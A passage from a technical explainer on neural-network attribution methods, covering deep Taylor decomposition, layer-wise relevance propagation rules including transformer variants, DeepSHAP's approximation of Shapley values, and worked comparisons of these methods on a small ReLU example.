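Because the z⁺-rule ignores negative contributions, it can give relevance to a feature that has no effect. For non-negative inputs, ReLU(ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₂)) equals x₁. At (1, 1), the rule passes all the relevance to the first inner neuron and then divides it equally between x₁ and x₂, although the network subtracts x₂ before the output.

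### Deeper networks

With one hidden layer, the relevance of a neuron is simply its output, so its dependence on the features is known. In a deeper network it also depends on the layers above. Montavon and colleagues offer two ways of modelling it. The first, the min-max model, trains a small one-layer network to predict each relevance from the layer below, and conserves relevance up to its prediction error. The second needs no training. If the layer above used the z⁺-rule, the relevance of neuron k is

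Rₖ = hₖ · cₖ, where cₖ = Σₗ wₖₗ⁺Rₗ / Σₘ hₘwₘₗ⁺

Here l runs over the neurons in the layer above, m runs over those in the same layer as k, and w⁺ is a weight with negative values replaced by zero. Montavon and colleagues argue that cₖ depends only weakly on the layer below, and treat it as a constant. Rₖ is then a ReLU neuron's output times a constant, which cancels from the shares, so the one-layer rules apply again. This training-free version uses the z⁺-rule in every layer except the first, which can use the w²- or zᴮ-rule. It takes one forward and one backward pass.

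In f, the factor c, which the method treats as constant, changes with x₁. The inner neuron ReLU(x₁) has an output of 3 and a relevance of 1, so c = 1/3, and its relevance is modelled as ReLU(x₁)/3, which has a root at x₁ = 0. But when x₂ is 1, the z⁺-rule actually gives this neuron a relevance of x₁ − 2, which reaches zero at x₁ = 2. As x₁ falls from 3 to 2, c falls from 1/3 to 0. The final numbers are unaffected, because the neuron has only one input to give its relevance to, but the root belongs to a different function from the one we set out to explain.

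### The 2015 experiments

Montavon and colleagues first tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits from MNIST. A network with 400 hidden neurons learned to output 100 if the pair contained a digit from 0 to 3 and 0 otherwise. The other digit, from 4 to 9, was a distractor. The researchers kept the biases at or below zero during training, as the derivation requires.

For each image, they plotted the sum of the pixel relevances against the network's output. The points for deep Taylor decomposition lay on the diagonal, while expanding the whole network at its nearest root lost much of the relevance. Deep Taylor decomposition conserves relevance by construction, as would an equal split among all pixels, so the plots mainly show how much the simpler method loses.

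In the heatmaps, all the methods placed most of the relevance on the correct digit, but the squared gradient also marked the empty border of the image. The w²-rule gave blurred maps that did not quite line up with the digit, probably because it divides relevance according to the weights, not the pixel values. The zᴮ-rule's maps were still blurred but covered the digit completely. With a second hidden layer, the trained and training-free models produced maps of similar quality.

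They then applied the training-free version to CaffeNet and GoogleNet, two image classifiers trained on photographs of 1,000 kinds of object. Some biases in these networks are positive, and these were assigned a share of the relevance as if they were neurons. The backward pass skipped the normalisation layers. The maps highlighted a shark's dorsal fin, the wheels of a motorbike and both frogs in a picture of two. For sheep against a background of the same colour, much of the relevance fell on the background.

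The maps for the two networks looked similar, which Montavon and colleagues counted as an advantage because the method worked without tuning for each architecture. The older propagation rules gave sharper maps but needed different settings for different networks. Similar maps are desirable if the two networks rely on the same parts of the picture, but the maps would also look similar if the method's results depended little on the network.

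### Whether the roots are valid

Sixt and Landgraf (2022) examined the roots in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition*. A ReLU network divides its input space into linear regions, and its gradient is constant within each one. A first-order expansion is exact if the root lies in the same region as the input or on that region's boundary. If the root lies outside the region, the error can be arbitrarily large.

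In f, the roots (2, 1) and (2.5, 1.5) are on the edge of the region that contains (3, 1), so the first backward step is sound. The next step is unsound because its root at x₁ = 0 lies where both f and its gradient are zero. Sixt and Landgraf prove that going layer by layer cannot enlarge the space for valid roots, because the valid region for a layer's relevance is never larger than the linear region of the network above it. Keeping the biases at or below zero does not help either. It makes the output zero at the origin, but the gradient may also be zero there, in which case the expansion explains none of the network's output.

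To see how often this happens, they built a network with three layers of ten neurons and random weights, and computed the roots explicitly for 1,000 inputs. No rule always produced roots with the same gradient as the input. With the later gamma rule, which gives extra weight to positive contributions, only 38.7% of the roots had the same gradient, and 13.85% had the same output as the input they were supposed to explain. One untrained network is enough to disprove a general claim, which was their only aim. It is weaker evidence of how large the errors are in trained networks, though larger networks generally have more and smaller regions.

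Sixt and Landgraf also object that the theory is too permissive. Suppose the first backward step gives neuron 1 a relevance of a₁ − ã₁, where a₁ is its value and ã₁ is its value at the root. The next step differentiates this expression. If the root does not change when a₁ changes slightly, the derivative is 1, as in ordinary backpropagation. Sixt and Landgraf prove that if the same holds for all the roots, the procedure gives the gradient times the difference between the input and a root, plus the relevance at that root. This is close to gradient times input, which deep Taylor decomposition was meant to improve on.

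If the root instead moves by s for each unit change in a₁, the derivative is 1 − s, and the theory does not determine s. One could therefore justify any explanation by choosing how the roots move. Replacing the ReLUs with smooth functions would remove the problem of linear regions, but each layer would then add a higher-order derivative, up to the nth order for n layers.

Each published rule fixes a particular root, but that choice needs a reason, and the permitted range of the inputs is not reason enough, as f shows. Deep Taylor decomposition also has no theorem like the one for Shapley values, where a short list of axioms leaves only one possible method. The derivation is best seen as a way of generating rules, which must then be justified in some other way.

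### Maps that barely depend on the class

A more practical fault of the z⁺-rule is that repeated backward steps make different starting lists of relevances more and more alike. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) traced this to the rule's positivity, as each step multiplies the list by a matrix with no negative entries.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and the step sends 70% of the first neuron's relevance to input 1 and 30% to input 2, and 40% and 60% of the second's. If one class starts with relevance (1, 0) and another with (0, 1), the results are:

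| Steps | First class | Second class |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| 1 | (0.7, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.6) |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) |
| 5 | (0.572, 0.428) | (0.570, 0.430) |

After five steps the starting point has almost no influence. Real networks have a different matrix in each layer, but Sixt and colleagues prove that the same thing happens under mild conditions. In the limit, the upper layers can change only the overall scale of the map, and that scale is lost when software adjusts the colours for display. Negative matrix entries can prevent this convergence by letting differences grow again.

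Sixt and colleagues tested the prediction on 200 photographs with two standard image classifiers, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. For methods with this fault, the maps for the correct class and a random class had a structural similarity very close to 1, where 1 means identical. For the other methods, the similarity was between 0.4 and 0.8. On VGG-16, a picture of a cat and a dog gave nearly the same map whether they computed it for the Persian cat or the King Charles spaniel.

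Sixt and colleagues also started the backward pass from pairs of random relevance vectors and measured how closely the results pointed in the same direction. Even in a network of only six layers, the median similarity under the z⁺-rule was within a millionth of 1. Among the methods with modified backpropagation rules, only DeepLIFT did not converge to a single direction, because its positive and negative contributions can affect each other. When they removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged too.

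People could easily overlook the fault because most benchmark photographs show a single object. A map that outlines the only object looks right whichever class it is meant to explain.

### Different rules for different layers

Relevance-propagation researchers had already noticed that one rule for all layers could be insensitive to the class. Kohlbrenner, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Best Practice in Explaining Neural Network Decisions with LRP*, describe the mixture that had become common:

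- Near the output, the dense layers use the ε-rule, which is the z-rule with a small constant added to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. It keeps negative relevance, and so keeps the classes apart.
- The convolutional layers use the αβ-rule, usually with α = 1 or 2, which gives less noisy maps.
- The input layer uses the zᴮ-rule or the flat rule, which divides relevance equally among a neuron's inputs.

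They tested the mixture of rules on about 10,000 photographs from one collection and 50,000 from another, measuring how much of the positive relevance fell inside boxes drawn around the objects. To check that the networks relied mainly on the objects, they covered either the object or the background with an average colour. Covering the object lowered the score more. The mixed rules located objects and distinguished between classes better than a single rule did.

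Sixt and colleagues found that the mixture solves only part of the problem. On VGG-16, which has several dense layers, the upper layers did affect the maps, but mostly by making some areas brighter and others dimmer. The fine detail still came from the convolutional layers, where the relevance converged as before. On ResNet-50, which has only one dense layer, the mixture did not prevent convergence across the whole picture.

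Arras and colleagues (2022) also defended the z⁺-rule, using questions about computer-generated scenes of simple objects. They found that the rule picked out the objects a question was about, and suggested that convergence might matter only in extremely deep networks. Sixt and Landgraf repeated the experiment with a network that answered 93.47% of the questions correctly. Changing the question changed the map considerably, but computing the map for a wrong answer instead of the right one made no visible difference.

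They explain this by the architecture, which combines the question with the image features before the final layers, so the question can influence the map without any information from the layers that choose the answer. The z⁺-rule passed a test of finding the right object but did not explain why the network gave one answer and not another.

### A different account of the same maps

Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025), in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, suggest that these maps show which information from the input the network has retained, and that reading them as scores is a mistake.

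Their argument starts from a network with one hidden layer and random weights. A neuron is active when its weights point broadly in the same direction as the input. Ordinary backpropagation adds some of these weights and subtracts others, so they largely cancel. Rules such as z⁺ drop the subtracted terms. The remaining weights all point broadly in the direction of the input, and with enough neurons they sum to roughly the input. Random weights therefore produce a recognisable copy of the input image. In a trained network, the upper layers no longer respond to the background, so the map keeps mainly the outline of the object.

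This account also covers guided backpropagation, which falls outside Sixt and colleagues' theorem because it does not multiply non-negative matrices. Zheng and colleagues also tested a case where they thought the two accounts disagreed. By their account, replacing the weights of VGG-16 with random ones should preserve the effect, while deleting most of the weights should destroy it. Deleting weights did change the maps far more than randomizing them did. This is not quite a fair test of the convergence theorem, because the theorem requires the inputs of different neurons to overlap, and deleting most connections reduces that overlap.

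Under either account, a z⁺ map may show what the network responded to in an image, but it is poor evidence of why the network scored one class above another.

### Rules for transformers

The derivations above cover ReLU networks, but current language models are transformers, which contain other operations. In an attention layer, each token's new representation is an average of "value" vectors from the tokens, weighted by how much attention it pays to each. With V for the values and A for the weights, the layer computes

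A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d), output = AV

Here d is the length of the vectors in Q and K. Q, K and V all depend on the input, so the layer multiplies two quantities that both depend on the input. If y = a · v with a = 0.5 and v = 4, gradient times input assigns 2 to each factor, for a total of 4, but y is only 2. Normalisation layers have the opposite effect. They divide their input by its standard deviation, so doubling the input leaves the output unchanged, and the gradient times input terms add up to zero.

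*XAI for Transformers* (2022) restores conservation by treating the attention weights and the standard deviation in layer normalization as constants during the backward pass. Attention and layer normalization are then linear, and relevance flows back through the values alone. According to *Playing the network backward* (2026), a newer method called DAVE does the same. The drawback is that a word gets no credit for directing attention to another word.

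Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, send relevance through the attention weights as well. They divide the relevance of a product equally between its two factors, so a and v would each get 1. For the softmax, they use a first-order expansion. If input xᵢ produces weight sᵢ, and that weight has relevance R(sᵢ), then

R(xᵢ) = xᵢ · (R(sᵢ) − sᵢ · Σⱼ R(sⱼ))

Softmax inputs of 2 and 0 give attention weights of about 0.88 and 0.12. If the first weight has a relevance of 1 and the second has none, the inputs receive relevances of 0.24 and 0. A constant term absorbs the other 0.76, so the features no longer account for the whole output. The division also depends on the inputs' offset, which is arbitrary. Adding 5 to both inputs doesn't change the attention weights, but it changes the relevances to about 0.83 and −0.60.

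The product rule has a similar weakness. If a network computes a product as (ab)c, c gets half of the relevance, but if it computes a(bc), a gets half. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) finds that AttnLRP's product rules also violate implementation invariance in attention layers.

Achtibat and colleagues present their rules as part of the deep Taylor framework, but they drop two of its original requirements. The reference point need not be a root, because the constant term absorbs the remainder, and relevance may be negative. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) shows that one can compute the relevance as gradient times input by changing only the products, normalisation layers and activation functions. The linear layers keep their negative weights, so the proof that z⁺ maps converge does not apply.

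Achtibat and colleagues tested these rules on language and image models, including LLaMA 2 and Mixtral, and found that they gave more faithful attributions than the gradient-based and perturbation methods in the comparison. One backward pass also gives the relevance of every internal neuron. The circuit-finding method *RelP* (2025) uses rules of this kind, and *Mitigating Multimodal LLMs Hallucinations via Relevance Propagation at Inference Time* (2026) applies them to models that take pictures and text.

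Rules that conserve relevance within each layer can still lose some of it at the input. A transformer receives each token's position as well as the token itself, and *Revisiting LRP* points out that existing rules don't account for position. The relevance due to word order is then not assigned to any feature.

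## Computing DeepSHAP values

Shapley values take far too long to compute exactly for most networks. DeepSHAP approximates them by computing exact Shapley values for small parts of a network, combining these using DeepLIFT's chain rule, and averaging the results over a set of baselines.

### The Shapley formula

The Shapley value of feature i is its average effect on the output over all orders in which the features can switch from baseline to actual value. Let v(S) be the output when the features in a set S have their actual values and the rest have their baseline values. Then

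φᵢ = Σ_S [|S|! · (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over every set S that leaves out i, and |S| is the number of features in S. The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the features in S switch before i.

In the running example, the two inputs can be switched from the baseline (0, 0) to their actual values in either order. If x₁ switches first, the output rises from 0 to 2, and then x₂ lowers it to 1. If x₂ switches first, the output stays at 0, and then x₁ raises it to 1. The Shapley value of x₁ is therefore (2 + 1)/2 = 1.5, and that of x₂ is (−1 + 0)/2 = −0.5. This calculation uses only outputs, so f and g get the same Shapley values.

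Computing exact Shapley values requires running the network for every possible set of features, and n features form 2ⁿ sets. Ancona, Öztireli and Gross (2019), in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values*, computed exact values for a network that predicts the severity of Parkinson's disease from 18 features. Explaining each prediction took 262,144 runs. They put the practical limit at 20 to 25 features. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so the number of sets is 237 digits long.

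One way around this is to sample. IME averages over random orders, and Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced alongside DeepSHAP, fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs for random sets. Both work with any model and approach the exact values as the number of samples grows, but they are noisy with few samples. Ancona and colleagues needed about four hours of sampling to get stable values for 50 MNIST digits.

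### Exact parts and a chain rule

DeepSHAP avoids sampling sets of features by using the structure of the network. Lundberg and Lee pointed out that three common components have Shapley values that are easy to compute exactly:

- In a linear layer, an input adds wᵢΔxᵢ to the sum whatever the order, so that is its Shapley value.
- An activation function such as a ReLU has one input, which gets the whole change in the output.
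- For the maximum of M inputs, sorting the inputs first reduces the computing time from the order of M · 2^M to M².

Lundberg and Lee illustrate Shapley values for the max function with a story about three men who together earn $1 for each point of the highest score among them. They score 5, 4 and 0, so they earn $5. Either of the first two could have earned the first $4 alone, so they share it equally, and the last dollar goes to the first man. Their Shapley values are $3, $2 and $0. Captum's DeepLIFT rule for max-pooling would give the first man all $5.

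The whole procedure is as follows:

1. Choose a background, which is a set D of baselines.
2. For one of the baselines, follow DeepLIFT's procedure, but take each multiplier from a Shapley value: the input's Shapley value within its component, divided by the change in that input.
3. Repeat step 2 for every baseline in D, and average the attributions.

For linear layers and activation functions, DeepSHAP uses the same multipliers as DeepLIFT's Linear and Rescale rules. In a network with only these components, DeepSHAP with one baseline is therefore identical to DeepLIFT with Rescale, which is why Ancona and colleagues left DeepSHAP out of their experiments.

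Each backward pass is complete, so the averaged attributions, like those of expected gradients, add up to the output minus the mean output over the background:

a₁ + … + aₙ = F(x) − (1/|D|) · Σ F(x′), summed over the baselines x′ in D

### The running example

Suppose the background consists of (0, 0) and (2, 0), the baselines from the expected gradients example. The attributions at (3, 1) should again add up to 0.5.

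| Baseline | Exact Shapley values | DeepSHAP on f | DeepSHAP on g |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) |
| (2, 0) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (1, −1) |
| Average | (1.25, −0.75) | (1.25, −0.75) | (1.5, −1) |

All three averages sum to 0.5, but the average for g does not give the correct Shapley values. The error comes from the baseline (0, 0). If x₂ switches before x₁, the input to g's outer ReLU falls to −1 and the output stays at 0, so x₂ has no effect. The exact calculation includes this order, which halves the share of x₂ from −1 to −0.5. DeepSHAP uses only the neuron values at the baseline and at the input, so it misses this order and gives x₂ the full −1.

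DeepSHAP solved every component of g exactly, so the error comes from how it combined them. As Ancona and colleagues note, the chain rule does not hold in general for Shapley values. DeepSHAP's answer for f was correct only by coincidence, because of the numbers used. At the input (4, 1) with baseline (0, 0), the exact values are (2.5, −0.5), but DeepSHAP gives about (2.67, −0.67) for f. RevealCancel would give the exact values for both networks in all of these cases, because each outer ReLU receives one positive and one negative change.

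### Averaging attributions instead of baselines

The 2017 version of DeepSHAP averaged the baselines first. In the running example, this gives (2, −1) for both networks, which sums to 1 instead of 0.5.

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019) proved in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values* that the right order is to compute attributions for each baseline and then average them. With a background set of baselines, the natural definition of v(S) is the mean output when the features in S come from the input and the others come from each baseline in turn, which treats the two groups of features as independent. The Shapley formula is a weighted sum of values of v, with fixed weights, so averaging the Shapley values across baselines gives the same result as using the mean output throughout. Averaging the baselines first is equivalent only if the model is linear.

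The proof applies to exact Shapley values. It justifies averaging over the background but does not address the error from the chain rule, as g shows.

The same paper reinterpreted DeepLIFT's two rules. Rescale treats all of a neuron's inputs as one player in the game, computes that player's Shapley value exactly, and divides it among the inputs in proportion to their contributions. RevealCancel does the same with two players, the positive and the negative changes. In 2021, Chen and colleagues generalised this to K groups of inputs, with computation that grows exponentially with K. More groups would make each neuron's shares more accurate, but even one group per input would not remove the error from chaining the layers together.

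Chen and colleagues also tested a variant of RevealCancel on a single neuron, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄ + 100), with a baseline of zeros and 100 random inputs between −1,000 and 1,000. The variant came much closer to the exact Shapley values than Rescale did, and somewhat closer than the original RevealCancel. But a single neuron is an easy case because attributions don't have to be chained through further layers.

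### The early evidence

Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in two simple stories and compared their answers with several methods. They gave 52 people the story of the three men and 30 people a story about a sickness score, which was 5 with either a fever or a cough alone but 2 with both. For a patient with both symptoms, the Shapley values are 1 for each symptom. In both stories, the most common answers agreed much better with Shapley values than with the alternatives. These studies support Shapley values as a way of sharing credit, but the stories are too simple to show how well DeepSHAP approximates Shapley values in a deep network.

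Lundberg and Lee also repeated DeepLIFT's test of erasing pixels to turn an 8 into a 3, on 20 random images. Erasing the pixels chosen by methods closer to Shapley values changed the network's log-odds more. Lundberg and Lee computed the SHAP values with Kernel SHAP, using 50,000 samples, so this result too is weak evidence about DeepSHAP's accuracy.

In 2019, Chen and colleagues tested DeepSHAP on simulated data with 60 features, using a neural network whose outputs fed a model made of decision trees. They replaced all the features with their means, then restored them in order of attribution and measured how quickly the predictions recovered. DeepSHAP did slightly better than IME with 4,000 samples and Kernel SHAP with 2,000. Chen and colleagues suggested that noise in the sampled estimates partly explained the difference.

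### Chains of models

The decision-tree experiment was possible because DeepLIFT's chain rule can connect any models, not only layers of one network, as long as some method divides each model's output completely among its inputs. For tree models, the TreeSHAP algorithm does this by quickly computing exact Shapley values. Chen and colleagues developed the idea of chaining models in 2021 and applied it to models owned by different institutions.

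For example, a bank might predict whether a customer will repay a loan using a fraud score from one company and a credit score from another, neither of which will reveal its model. With DeepSHAP, the bank can divide its prediction among its own features and the two scores. It then sends each company the share attributed to its score, the company divides that share among the features behind the score, and the bank collects the results. Nobody has to share a model, but all three must use the same people as baselines. IME and Kernel SHAP would need access to all three models.

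Chen and colleagues simulated this arrangement with a public dataset of home-equity loans. They trained tree models for the bank and the fraud score, and a neural network for the credit score. They also explained a network that extracted features from MNIST digits for a tree model to classify. In a third experiment, they explained a tree model of mortality and treated its prediction error, or loss, as the last step in the chain. In removal tests, they replaced the features that had the largest attributions with average values and measured the effect. The comparison included LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the original model's behaviour near one input.

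| Output explained | Performance of the model | Speed of DeepSHAP | Removal test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a digit is a zero | 99.8% accuracy | About 10 times faster than the sampling methods | Better than Kernel SHAP and LIME; similar to IME |
| Loan repayment | AUC of 0.681 | Several orders of magnitude faster than IME and Kernel SHAP; about 10 times faster than LIME | Close to the best methods; much better than LIME |
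| Error in predicting mortality | AUC of 0.868 | About 100 times faster than all three | Best for features that reduced the error; close to the best for those that increased it |

AUC measures how well a model ranks cases, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The speed figures depend on how many samples the other methods use. For the digits, Chen and colleagues used 100,000 samples.

The removal tests do not measure how close attributions are to exact Shapley values. Kernel SHAP converges to those values when run without regularisation (a penalty that simplifies the fitted regression), yet it did worse than DeepSHAP on the digits. Chen and colleagues suggest that the software's default regularisation may explain why Kernel SHAP's maps looked different for some images.

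Explaining the error was useful for finding faults in data. Chen and colleagues converted weights from kilograms to pounds in two of the later rounds of a survey dataset. Attributions for the predicted risk barely revealed the change. Attributions for the error revealed it only among people who had died, because the wrong weights had caused many wrong predictions for them. The model associated higher weight with lower mortality, so among survivors the mistake only made its correct predictions more confident.

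The chain can also introduce an error. When an intermediate value is the same at the baseline and at the input, its multiplier is zero divided by zero. DeepLIFT then uses the derivative, but the rule of Chen and colleagues for passing attributions between models sets the ratio to 0. Suppose one institution computed everything in f up to the last ReLU and another applied the ReLU. For the baseline (2, 0), the value passed between them is 1 both times, so both features would get 0 instead of 1 and −1. The average over the two baselines would then be (0.75, −0.25), which still sums to 0.5 but differs from the result for the undivided network.

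### How large the bias is

*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions*, a 2022 review co-written by all three developers of the 2019 version, classifies DeepSHAP's estimates as biased, meaning that the error remains no matter how many samples one uses. The review still describes the method as useful because the computation it requires grows only with the size of the network and the number of baselines. It identifies no unbiased method for ordinary deep networks that is also fast, whereas exact methods exist for linear models and trees.

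Deep Approximate Shapley Propagation (DASP), from Ancona and colleagues, is slower than DeepSHAP but more accurate. It groups the orders in which features can switch by k, the number of features that switch before feature i. For each k from 0 to n − 1, it estimates the mean output over random sets of k other features, with and without i switched. It then averages the difference between these two means over all values of k to estimate the Shapley value of i.

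DASP avoids running the network on many sets by representing each neuron's input as a normal distribution. If the n terms wᵢxᵢ that could enter a first-layer neuron have mean μ and variance σ², the sum of k randomly chosen terms has mean kμ and variance kσ²(n − k)/(n − 1). DASP passes the means and variances through the later layers with known formulas. It assumes that a neuron's inputs vary independently, but in deeper layers they depend on the same features, so DASP is biased too.

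Ancona and colleagues compared the methods on the Parkinson's data, DNA sequences and MNIST. As reference values, they used exact Shapley values for the Parkinson's data and estimates from long sampling runs for the other two. DASP was closer to the reference values than integrated gradients or either DeepLIFT rule on every dataset, and sampling needed many more runs of the network to match it. On the DNA data, the best method with a single backward pass was DeepLIFT's mixture of Rescale and RevealCancel. Since DeepSHAP with a single zero baseline is equivalent to Rescale, the comparison measures DeepSHAP's bias fairly directly, at least for that baseline.

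DASP is accurate but needs a lot of computation. Using every value of k takes n² evaluations, or 614,656 for an MNIST digit, and each one requires about twice the usual computation. Ancona and colleagues found that a few values of k were enough, but even then the number of evaluations is a multiple of the number of features. DASP was also designed for a baseline of zeros, and its published formulas cover only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling.

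*Shapley Explanation Networks* (2021) instead changes the network so that it computes its own Shapley values during the forward pass. Each hidden unit has only a few inputs, typically two to four, so its exact Shapley values are quick to compute. According to the 2022 review, the values for the whole network are exact with one hidden layer but biased with more, and the restricted networks predict less accurately than ordinary ones.

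Chen and colleagues renamed the method G-DeepSHAP in the version of their paper published in 2022, where they recommend it for debugging models and finding scientific leads to study further. For high-stakes decisions, they suggest running a method with stronger guarantees to completion, or using a model that people can interpret directly. This seems sensible, although lenders who cannot share their models may have neither option.

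### Choosing the background

The background determines which comparison the attributions explain. Chen and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people would die within 15 years and explained its prediction for a 74-year-old man. His age and sex had large attributions when the background was 1,000 people drawn from the whole survey. When the background was men over 60, his sex no longer mattered, his age mattered less, and his physical activity mattered much more. Doctors and epidemiologists would probably find the second comparison more useful, because the man cannot change his age or sex.

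To choose such groups automatically, they divided the survey into eight clusters by age and sex and used the cluster nearest to the person as the background. In a removal test on 1,137 older men, this did much better than a background drawn from everyone. But the test replaced the removed features with the average values for older men, which favoured attributions that used the same group as the background. The test therefore confirms that the background matches the question, but it doesn't show that older men are the right comparison.

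SHAP's documentation for its deep explainer recommends a background of 100 baselines for a good estimate and 1,000 for a very good one. The amount of computation rises in proportion to the number N of baselines, while the sampling error falls roughly as 1/√N, so going from 100 to 1,000 takes ten times as much computation and reduces the error by a factor of about three. Chen and colleagues found that 1,000 baselines gave consistent attributions, and they suggest repeating the calculation with different random backgrounds to check. Researchers often use fewer; *Benchmarking explanation methods for mental state decoding with deep learning models*, which studies networks that classify brain scans, used 50. When the number has to be small, the 2022 review suggests choosing the baselines by clustering so that they cover the data better.

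A larger background reduces the sampling error but does not remove the bias. If we draw baselines at random from (0, 0) and (2, 0), the typical sampling error in the share of x₁ in g falls from 0.05 with 100 draws to about 0.016 with 1,000. But the share converges to 1.5, while the exact Shapley value is 1.25.

### The shap library

The deep explainer in the shap library works with TensorFlow and PyTorch, but its documentation does not list the layers it supports. The safest choices are the layers used in SHAP's *PyTorch Deep Explainer MNIST example*, which are convolutions, max-pooling, ReLUs, dropout and linear layers. The R package innsight also offers DeepSHAP, and its *Deep Shapley additive explanations (DeepSHAP)* gives the same completeness condition, that the attributions sum to the prediction minus the mean prediction.

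By default, the shap library checks that condition each time. As with DeepLIFT, the check can detect a layer that the software handles wrongly, but not the bias from the chain rule, because DeepSHAP's attributions for g sum to exactly the right value.

The check sometimes fails in practice. In April 2024, SHAP's *Issues* page listed a report that the explainer's values for a TensorFlow model did not sum to the model's output, and another of a warning about an unrecognised PyTorch layer, Chomp1d. Later releases may have fixed these problems. Users can switch off the check, and another project's developers did so when it failed in their tests of PyTorch models, though they acknowledged on GitHub that the values might then be inaccurate. Finding the layer responsible or using a sampling method for that model is safer, because switching off the check does not correct the attributions.

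## When the methods give the same answer and why they differ

The table below lists each method's attributions for the running example. The baseline is (0, 0), except in the last two rows, which average over the baselines (0, 0) and (2, 0). Some of the agreement at (3, 1) is coincidental, so the last column shows the attributions with x₁ raised to 4, where f returns 2.

| Method | f at (3, 1) | g at (3, 1) | f at (4, 1) |
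|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | (3, −1) | (3, −1) | (4, −1) |
| Switching off one feature at a time | (1, −1) | (1, −1) | (2, −1) |
| Integrated gradients | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2.67, −0.67) |
| Exact Shapley values | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT with RevealCancel | (1.5, −0.5) | (1.5, −0.5) | (2.5, −0.5) |
| DeepLIFT with Rescale; DeepSHAP with one baseline | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | (2.67, −0.67) |
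| Relevance propagation, z-rule | (1.5, −0.5) | (2, −1) | (2.67, −0.67) |
| Deep Taylor, z⁺-rule | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Deep Taylor, w²-rule | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Expected gradients, two baselines | (1.25, −0.75) | (1.25, −0.75) | (2.33, −0.83) |
| DeepSHAP, two baselines | (1.25, −0.75) | (1.5, −1) | (2.33, −0.83) |

Gradient times input uses only the slope at the input and ignores the flat first half of the line from the baseline, so its shares at (3, 1) add up to 2 instead of 1. Switching off one feature at a time gives a total of 0, because the output falls from 1 to 0 without x₁ and rises from 1 to 2 without x₂. Each change correctly measures the effect of removing one feature while keeping the other, but the two changes need not add up to the effect of removing both.

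Integrated gradients and Shapley values are both complete, but they use different points between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients moves the two features together along a straight line, while Shapley values switch them one at a time, passing through (3, 0) or (0, 1) when the input is (3, 1). At that input, the outer ReLU of f is on for half of the line, and switching x₂ lowers the output by 1 in one of the two orders, so both methods give x₂ an attribution of −1/2. At (4, 1), the ReLU is on for two thirds of the line, so integrated gradients gives x₂ −2/3, while Shapley values still give it −1/2 because x₂ still lowers the output in only one of the two orders.

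Rescale uses only each neuron's values at the two ends of the line. In g, the sum entering the outer ReLU starts at 0, falls to −1/3 a third of the way along, returns to 0 halfway and ends at 1. The ReLU is therefore off for the first half of the line, but Rescale compares only the end values, 0 and 1, and treats it as fully on, so x₂ gets the whole −1. In f, the sum rises steadily from −1 to 1, so the end values are enough. The z-rule matches Rescale because the inner neurons and the output are all 0 at the baseline, so dividing a neuron's output is the same as dividing its change.

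RevealCancel matches the Shapley values because it averages over the two orders in which the positive and negative changes to each outer ReLU's input can be applied. The two deep Taylor rules differ from all the other methods because they don't allow negative relevance. The methods in the last two rows divide a different total, the output minus its average over two baselines.

### Networks without biases

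Some agreements are not accidents. The simplest concerns a ReLU network that has no biases, with a baseline of all zeros. For any positive α, ReLU(αz) = α · ReLU(z), and a weighted sum without a bias scales in the same way. Multiplying the input by α therefore multiplies every neuron in the first layer by α, then every neuron in the second, and so on up to the output:

F(αx) = α · F(x)

Differentiating both sides with respect to xᵢ gives

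α · ∂F/∂xᵢ(αx) = α · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

The α cancels, so wherever the gradient exists at x, it is the same at every point αx on the line from zero to x. Its average along the line is then just its value at x, and

IGᵢ(x) = xᵢ · ∂F/∂xᵢ(x)

In such a network, gradient times input is complete, and one backward pass gives the exact integral.

*Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) proves a more general version, for functions where F(αx) = αᵏ · F(x) with k of at least 1. The gradient at αx is then αᵏ⁻¹ times the gradient at x. This factor averages 1/k as α goes from 0 to 1, so integrated gradients equals gradient times input divided by k. For example, x₁x₂² has k = 3. At (1, 1) its gradient is (1, 2), so the attributions are (1/3, 2/3).

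Rescale also gives this answer, because without biases every neuron is 0 at the zero baseline. The slope Rescale uses at a ReLU is therefore ReLU(z)/z, which is 1 or 0, the same as the derivative. The z-rule gives the same answer too, and so does DeepSHAP with that single baseline if the network has no max-pooling. The remaining methods do not, for example on the bias-free neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) at (3, 1), where the output is 2.

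| Method | Attributions |
|---|---|
| Gradient times input, integrated gradients, Rescale, DeepSHAP with one baseline, z-rule | (3, −1) |
| Shapley values, RevealCancel | (2.5, −0.5) |
| z⁺-rule | (2, 0) |
| w²-rule | (1, 1) |

The neuron is on along the whole line from (0, 0) to (3, 1), so the methods in the first row treat it as linear. Shapley values also depend on the output at (0, 1), where the neuron is off.

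Because of the constant −1, the outputs of f and g are not proportional to the input. Doubling the input from (3, 1) to (6, 2) triples their output, from 1 to 3.

### Backpropagation with other slopes

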